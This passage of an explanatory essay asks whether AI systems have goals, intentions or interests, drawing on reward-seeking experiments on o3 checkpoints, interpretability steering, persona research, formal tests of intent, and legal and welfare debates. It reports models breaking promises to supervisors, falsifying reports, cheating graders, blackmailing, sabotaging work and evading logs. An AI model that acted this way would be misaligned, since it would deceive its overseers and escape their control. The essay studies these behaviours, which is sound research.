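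This comes close to testing Lewis's definition of desire. Like the novelist who moved to the library, a model that wants high marks should switch to loops once it believes that loops earn them, whereas a model that writes comprehensions only out of habit should keep writing them.

Højmark and colleagues tried this on four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint to test conflicts over three matters of coding style. Each conflict was between two of the following: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and some invented EU regulations. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gap changed comparatively little.

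They also tested whether the model keeps a promise, which matters more than coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't complete its task without the tool. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

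| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time, so the 9 percent result is the one that needs explaining. Both sets of documents discuss honesty at length but differ in who wants it. The model mostly kept its promise when it had learned that doing so would earn marks, even though it had also learned that the company's leaders wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

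This is good evidence for a goal in Lewis and Stalnaker's sense, because the same aim led to opposite actions when the model's beliefs changed. It doesn't show whether the model enjoyed getting marks, so someone who shares Smithies's view can deny that the model wanted them.

Cheating by itself would be much weaker evidence, as Alexander Meinke, who supervised the study, explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). An AI steering a boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles because this scored points. It had found an unintended way to get reward, but it had no concept of reward and so wasn't reasoning about it. Conversely, a model might decide not to rig a test because a grader would probably notice. It would then be doing what its developers intended, but in order to get a good score.

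### How far does the result extend?

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method mostly identified the right aim. However, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. That training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 points to 86 in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

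But the rise over the course of training comes from a single run of one model, on mostly short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by a researcher who posts as vigji, reports that the effect didn't replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. Perhaps Olmo never learned to seek reward, or perhaps the fake documents didn't change its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, since they had needed many attempts to get their own documents to work.

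It is also unclear how well reward-seeking describes models in ordinary use. One participant in an argument quoted in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* says that a model that always sought reward would be much more annoying and less useful than the models people use every day. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a particular kind of input, such as coding tasks that resemble its training, and don't claim that any model always seeks reward.

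A model can behave differently in different settings while pursuing the same goal in all of them, just as a driver who slows down only near speed cameras wants to avoid fines on every road. To tell whether a model has one goal or different goals in different settings, researchers would have to change both whether it believes it is being graded and what it believes the grader likes.

### Why would training produce a reward-seeker?

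An AI system can score well in training without reasoning about the grader, by learning a separate "local" skill for each kind of task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when training would favour reasoning about the grader. On each attempt at a task, the system either reasons about what the grader rewards or relies on a local skill. Training reinforces whichever approach does better, and each approach improves with practice. If there is only one kind of task, the local skill may improve fast enough for training to favour it.

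If a system trains on a hundred kinds of task, it may practise a trick for sorting lists on only one of them, but it can practise reasoning about the grader on all hundred. So if what it learns about graders carries over between tasks, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it was very rare at first. Hubinger and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that varied environments favour networks that search. The toy model's creator calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task directly never helps the system on attempts where it also considers the grader.

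Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers have tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If that is right, an open model like Olmo might start to seek reward when trained on more kinds of task. Testing this would be a useful follow-up to vigji's experiment.

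A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a system with 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Only an answer's hidden quality affects its chance of reward, but higher-quality answers also tend to have a second trait. For example, if long answers are right 60 percent of the time and short ones 40 percent, training a model only on whether its answers are right will still tend to make them longer.

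Selection theorists would compare a trait like this to the heart's thumping sound, which evolution didn't select for its effects. If a lasting drive spread through a model in the same way, it would still steer the model, but Papineau might say that the model doesn't have the corresponding goal, because training never selected the drive for its effects.

### Changing a state inside the model

The fake documents change a model's beliefs through further training. Other researchers find a pattern of activity inside a model and strengthen, weaken or replace it while the model runs.

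In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit's. Before the model began writing that line, the researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", although that doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

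The replacement lines made sense, so the pattern affected the words before the ending as well as the ending itself. This fits Ngo and colleagues' idea of an internally represented goal fairly well, though the goal lasted for only one line. The finished couplet alone wouldn't have shown this, since a writer can also find a rhyme only at the last moment.

Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 has different internal patterns for training environments that are easy to exploit and those that aren't. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, as we would expect if it was using that representation to get reward. But steering can also make a model worse at everything, so it would help to know whether equally strong steering against unrelated patterns lowers reward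 as much.

The pattern for "desperate" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the model blackmail more often, probably plays a different role. Despair can change what a person is willing to do to reach a goal without determining what the goal is. If the pattern works like that, it is more like a looming deadline than the novelist's desire to finish her book.

These experiments provide more direct support than a behavioural test can for accounts that require particular states inside a system. They are also evidence that these models aren't tables of stored answers, because changing an entry in a table wouldn't lead it to compose a new line.

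### Nim's signs

In the 1970s several groups tried to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which many people took as a sign of creativity. Herbert Terrace taught signs to another chimpanzee, Nim. After reviewing the videotapes, he concluded that Nim was mostly copying signs that his teachers had just made.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on ape language with studies of whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The paper argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. It urges researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

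Anecdotes about reward-seeking are easy to find. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes a user asking a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of text shows that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers "4". The written reasoning of such models can be hard to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes one model that reasons about what "they" want it to think they want, at such length that the result "permits nearly any interpretation". Quoting one paragraph of this as proof of a secret goal would repeat the "water bird" mistake of relying on a single ambiguous example.

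The o3 study as a whole is more convincing. Højmark and colleagues say they cherry-picked their example transcripts, but they base their conclusions on hundreds of attempts per condition. They define reward-seeking as a change in behaviour caused by a change in beliefs about the grader, which makes their theory falsifiable. They also used the invented EU regulations as a control, and the late checkpoint didn't come to favour them.

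The comparison with Nim also works differently for reward-seeking. His responses to his teachers' cues were a problem because they explained his signing without language. If a model gives whatever answer it thinks its examiner wants, that undermines most claims about its values, including those based on the 500 outcomes. But it is what a reward-seeker would do. A clever reward-seeker might also hide its reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues show models that notice a test for reward-seeking and side with the user because they expect graders to approve. To avoid this, the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

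### Does looking inside help?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), Friedman and Duede say that we can learn little about a model's mental states from patterns inside it until we know how it behaves in a wide range of situations.

One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. During a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and build her case on it, while believing that he did it. To tell which attitude she has, we would watch what she does outside the courtroom or when the stakes change. A probe, a small program trained to detect a property from a model's internal activity, may be unable to distinguish the two attitudes. It might also detect the wrong property. Researchers trained a probe to recognize true statements, but it failed on sentences containing "not", so it had learned to detect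 something other than truth.

Friedman and Duede borrow another example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and scientists used to study them by applying signals to the whole fish. By watching the fish hunt, scientists realized that whole-body signals were mostly for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

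The same worry applies to the grader pattern in Claude Fable 5. It might represent the grader, or something that usually comes with graders in training, such as a task with a single right answer. Steering alone won't settle which, but varying the situation could. For instance, researchers could check whether the pattern appears when a user asks for help marking school essays.

That is a reason to combine the two methods, and Friedman and Duede don't object. They think work on a model's internals is worth pursuing and claim only that it isn't the largest part of the explanation. Behavioural evidence also has limits, as Armstrong and Mindermann's coffee drinker showed, and researchers had to change the model's internal state to show that it chose "rabbit" before writing the line.

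Friedman and Duede also discuss that couplet, in response to a philosopher who doubts that such states are intentions, because an intention is supposed to settle what to do, while a rival rhyme still has some influence on the line after the model has selected another. Friedman and Duede reply that people who make plans often keep a second option open. Someone who intends to drive to the coast may choose a route that passes the station in case the car breaks down. So the rival word may show that the model is planning well, but we can't tell whether it does by studying the word on its own.

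They would probably like the o3 study's focus on behaviour, but they would want more variety than short coding tasks. A distinction similar to theirs between belief and acceptance also applies to goals. The late checkpoint may want marks everywhere, or it may make earning marks its aim whenever it seems to be taking a test, as the lawyer accepts her client's innocence in court.

### Who has the goal?

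These experiments do not show whether a goal belongs to the neural network, to a character it plays, or to something that exists only within one conversation.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a part. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. A model can answer the questions too, but it never chooses an object. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate that reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the model similarly keeps open many characters that fit the conversation so far, instead of playing a single definite one.

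We could test goals in a similar way by stopping an agent halfway through a task and restarting it twenty times from that point. If it worked towards the same outcome each time, it had probably settled on the goal by then. The couplet shows that a model sometimes settles on an aim before acting on it. A reasoning model could also write its chosen object in its notes before the first question.

In his paper on quasi-desires, Chalmers asks what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. He favours whatever the messages in a conversation have in common, a kind of instance or thread that lasts as long as the conversation does. The network seems a poor candidate because it can be a villain for one user and a nurse for another at the same moment. The hardware is no better, since a company may use different machines for successive messages in one conversation.

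That fits a villain a user has requested, but some of the experiments suggest something longer-lasting. Mazeika and colleagues sampled each answer independently, so no single conversation contained the ranking they found. It must belong to something the conversations share, which could be the network or the assistant character it normally plays. The fake documents changed the network's weights, and their effects likewise appeared across hundreds of separate attempts.

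Recent work on personas favours the assistant character. Researchers at Anthropic describe a "persona selection model", in which a network learns from human writing to play many characters and later training selects among them. Training the network to cheat on coding tasks may then select a character who cheats and behaves badly in other ways too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes an Anthropic experiment in which this seems to have happened. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. One remedy was to change the prompt during training so that cheating no longer went against what the developers wanted. That fits the persona view, because permitted cheating, like bluffing at poker, needn't be a sign of dishonesty. But the paper also describes cheating that didn't spread into anything so serious, so training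 a network to cheat doesn't always select such a character.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* mostly uses "motivations" to mean features inside a network that help it simulate personas, and says explicitly that it isn't claiming models have felt desires. On this view, the character has the goal because of a state of the network.

Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party, and their results show how a role can become more permanent. They first told a model to act on behalf of, for example, the grader. They kept the attempts in which it did so, had the model rewrite its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained it on the result. The trained model tended to please the grader without being told to. It isn't obvious what else would have to change for us to say that the model was no longer playing a role.

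### A storm with sprinklers

If a character has the goal, perhaps the goal is like simulated rain and nobody really wants anything. When an actress playing a thief snatches a purse on stage, we treat the thief's greed as pretended because the actress's other desires better explain what she does. She gives the purse back after the curtain falls because she wants to give a good performance, not to keep the money.

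A model that plays a thief at a user's request is often like an actress in that role, and it goes back to being helpful if the user says the game is over. The late o3 checkpoint is different, because nobody in those tasks asked it to play someone who cares about marks, and there was no agreed moment for it to stop. Shanahan and colleagues doubt that there is an agent with its own agenda behind a chatbot's characters. If they are right, we can't dismiss the character's goal by pointing to what the performer really wants, as we can with an actress.

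A functionalist should then say that the character has a goal for as long as some state of the network functions as one, even if that is only an afternoon. Searle would call it an as-if goal however long it lasted.

The character's actions are real on either view. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot tricks someone into sending money to a real bank account, it will be little comfort to learn that the chatbot was only playing a role. Similarly, the Hollywood storm is a performance, but it still gets the actors wet.

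## Does attributing intent, responsibility or interests to an AI need real goals?

A bank that wants to stop a chatbot from tricking its customers only has to predict what the chatbot will do. Prediction may not be enough for a court that has to decide whether the chatbot's false statements were intentional and who should repay the money, or for someone who wonders whether retiring the chatbot is bad for it.

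### Intended or only foreseen?

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that an intention is a commitment to a plan, not just a strong desire. The novelist can want to spend August in the library and also want to spend it at the seaside. Once she intends to go to the library, the question is settled unless something new comes up, so she turns down a friend's beach house without reconsidering her plans and starts working out where to stay. It would be irrational for her to intend to do both while knowing that she couldn't, though not to want both.

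An AI agent could have a commitment like this without feeling anything. It would have to keep to its plan, fill in the missing steps and turn down tasks that conflicted with it.

Formal definitions mostly address the narrower question of what an agent was acting for. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent using only probabilities for its beliefs and utilities for its preferences. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome.

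Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this definition and illustrate it with a man called Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 50 to Bob, losing the garage costs him 20, and he likes Alice enough for the loss of her car to cost him 5. To find out which effects he intends, we imagine that each one would happen whatever he did:

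| What would happen anyway | Value of burning | Value of not burning | Does he still burn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 | 0 | yes |
| Alice loses her car | 25 | −5 | yes |
| Bob gets the payout | 25 | 50 | no |

Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be lost anyway, so he foresees losing the car but doesn't intend it.

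The test needs an adjustment for people who act for several reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if either one were about to die anyway, in order to kill the other, so the simple test implies that he intends neither death. Both papers therefore use the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway.

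The test also counts means as intended. If making coffee requires a robot to buy beans and avoid being switched off, the robot intends both, because it would skip either step if the result were certain anyway.

Legal intent can be broader, because it can include indirect intent, which covers the nearly certain side effects of what a person directly intends. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, even though they don't intend them by this test.

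### GPT-4 and the banana

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that doesn't require knowing a system's beliefs or utilities. The experimenter arranges for an outcome to happen regardless of what the system does, then checks whether the system's behavior changes. They told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana". When the user asked whether to have a banana for breakfast, GPT-4 agreed. When the user suggested an apple instead, it kept hinting at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but did not intend the user to say "apple".

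Another result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4 stopped helping when the user would have the knowledge either way, a naive reading is that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized that it was translating instructions for making C-4 until the user said so, in which case it didn't intend to teach the user how to make it. Or it may have recognized the instructions all along, and the explicit mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee only that the user knew how to make C-4, but it also named C-4. A better experiment would name C-4 in both requests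 and vary only whether the user already knew how to make it.

Intention in this sense depends on how a system responds to changes in its situation, so it is a matter of organization and requires neither feeling nor any particular material. (Searle would call it as-if intention.) Bratman's kind of intention also requires commitment, which is a matter of organization too. Ward and colleagues think their definition covers commitment because it applies to an agent's whole policy. But a machine could satisfy the definition while recalculating the best action from scratch at every step, and such a machine wouldn't be committed to anything in Bratman's sense.

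### When is a false statement a lie?

Ward and colleagues note that the traditional definition of lying includes an intention to deceive. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, who built a lie detector for language models, left intention out of their definition because it "is not clearly defined for LLMs". They say, roughly, that a model lies if it outputs something false when it demonstrably has the right answer.

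Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells guests that only two rooms are left, although its database lists forty. It is lying by Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition. Whether it is lying in the traditional sense depends on why it says this. If it leaves the claim out when a guest already believes rooms are scarce, that is some evidence that it uses the claim to create that belief. If it adds the claim to every message, it probably doesn't intend to deceive anyone, though whoever wrote its instructions might.

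A consumer protection agency has good reason to use the definition that doesn't require intent, since the guests are misled either way. But someone who wants to know what the chatbot will try when guests stop believing its claim needs the one that requires intent.

### Who pays for the damage?

In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model falsely states that a senator committed a crime, and the model can't know or intend anything, the senator may have no case. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts treat the model like a faulty product and ask whether the people who designed, trained and used it took reasonable care.

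Ayres and Balkin argue that the law looks into people's minds partly to protect their freedom. For example, people who fear being sued for honest mistakes may keep quiet about things that are true. Today's AI programs have no such freedom to protect. Where a law can't do without intent, Ayres and Balkin would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

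Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame shows how little this requires of the machine. Where one option is more likely than another to lead to a bad outcome, the measure is

blame = (difference in probability) × (N − extra cost of the safer option) / N

where a larger N means that cost is less of an excuse. Suppose an untested chatbot has a 30 percent chance of defaming someone, and testing would reduce this to 5 percent at a cost of 10. With N = 100, the company's degree of blame for releasing it untested is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The formula doesn't mention intention. The probabilities also needn't be the ones the company believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, and they judge the doctor by what the warnings would have told them.

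Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, think we should measure how much an AI system behaves like something with intentions. They score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without being told to), commitment over time and coherence, then average the scores. They give a system that drafts commercial contracts about 3, the second-highest of five levels, and suggest that a lawyer should approve its key clauses. They use the score to decide how closely people should supervise a system, not whether the system is to blame.

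The test is only a proposal, and Chiappetta and Mahari say nobody has validated it. The average score is also an odd way to measure danger. A persistent system with no foresight could score 4, 0, 4, 4 and 3, which also averages 3, and giving it some foresight would raise its score even if that made it safer. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards, which seems more useful.

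If the contract system added a clause that ruined a client, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the lawyer had met the high standard of care that lawyers owe their clients. Chiappetta and Mahari's test would apply earlier, when the firm was deciding how much to check the system's work. The two proposals are compatible, and a high score on the test might help show that more checking was reasonable.

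Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite Ayres and Balkin among those who deny too quickly that AI can have intentions. They argue that legal intent was never simply a report on someone's mind. In a well-known American case, a court made a man sell his farm, although he said he had been joking when he agreed, because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular purposes, based partly on how persistently it pursues an objective. In fifty trials with repeated setbacks, the agents they tested sometimes gave up but never switched objectives.

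They fear that if courts ignore this kind of behaviour, developers, operators and users will each blame the system's autonomy. But like Ayres and Balkin, they want a human or a company to be liable, so the two sides disagree mostly about the reasoning. Both proposals are hard to apply when there is no one to hold liable. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that non-human legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position.

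On a common view, which List (2024) notes in *Can AI systems have free will?*, an AI can itself be morally responsible only if it has free will. List gives three conditions for free will: the system acts on beliefs and desires, it has more than one option, and those beliefs and desires cause its actions. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase doesn't meet them, but he thinks an AI system could.

Gervais and Nay object to making AI systems criminally liable because nobody can punish, deter or shame them. But one o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it had learned that honesty would earn marks, which suggests that deterrence, at least, may be possible. Shaming an AI is harder if shame has to be felt. An AI's own responsibility may therefore depend on feeling as well as organization, but the legal proposals can work even if the system has no real goals.

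### Can anything be good or bad for an AI?

On desire-satisfaction theories of welfare, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. These theories explain why many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any pleasures they chose. Someone who wants to write a novel, for example, would get only the experience of writing one in the machine.

If such a theory is true and the party planner in Smallville really wanted its party, then the party was good for the agent and cancelling it would have been bad. An as-if desire would predict the agent's behaviour just as well, but satisfying it would not make the agent better off, just as reaching the sea does not make a river better off. So whether the desire is real matters much more here than in the legal cases.

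*AI Wellbeing* argues that language agents may already have welfare. The usual objection is that only conscious beings can have welfare. People who follow Smithies would say that an agent without feelings has no desires to satisfy. Others could accept that it has desires but deny that satisfying them does it any good, because it isn't conscious.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have two main replies to the second group. If a publisher accepts the novelist's book while she is asleep, her life seems to improve right away, though she feels nothing. An opponent can answer that she is still capable of consciousness. But then a being that had this capacity and never used it could also have welfare, which makes it less clear why consciousness should matter.

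Next, they imagine a being that behaves just like a human but feels nothing. If satisfying its desires did it no good, it is hard to see how adding a single permanent experience of blank white could change that. This is a good argument against treating consciousness as a separate requirement for wellbeing. It is weaker against the view that wanting something must involve feeling, because the experience of white has nothing to do with wanting, for example, a party.

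The desire theory also has odd results if any disposition to act counts as a desire. Someone could fill a data centre with agents that wanted only to output the number 7, let them do it, and apparently create a huge amount of welfare very easily. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that only desires involving genuine attraction count, but this might not exclude an agent that reasoned its way to each 7.

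They do exclude companies, arguing that whenever Microsoft does something, an employee has thought about Microsoft doing it, much as a puppeteer thinks about each of a puppet's movements. The Smallville agent has no puppeteer, since no person decided on each invitation.

Interests therefore depend on organization if desires do and satisfying them is enough for welfare. If wanting something or benefiting from it requires feeling, then having interests requires feeling too. The material matters only if real desires or feelings depend on it, and Searle and Seth suggest in different ways that they do.

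### Should we stop saying that AI systems want things?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues for much more restraint in using mental language about AI. It compares seeing a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in the clouds, and lists 21 risks of treating AI systems as human-like. For instance, some users of the companion chatbot Replika put its apparent needs before their own. If people say "the AI decided" to reject a loan, they may forget that a bank chose the system and its settings.

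There is little evidence that wording causes these harms. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that few of the studies they review changed the human-like framing and measured the effect. In one study that did something similar, people didn't see a system as more human-like overall when it called itself "I" instead of "the system".

Refusing to use mental language also has a drawback. List argues that if we describe AI systems only in terms of their low-level algorithms, we miss what they can do. Suppose an engineer reads that an agent's output "contained a command that disabled the log". She might block that command and consider the problem solved. If she instead reads that the agent is trying to avoid being logged, she will also check what it does next, which is the right response if the description is accurate.

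Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as shorthand when the writer makes their scope clear, and they suggest calling AI agents "agentic tools", which pursue specified goals without human-like intentions. The engineer could therefore write in her report that the agent tried three ways of avoiding the log after she blocked the first. She would need a different kind of evidence to say that it was afraid of being caught.
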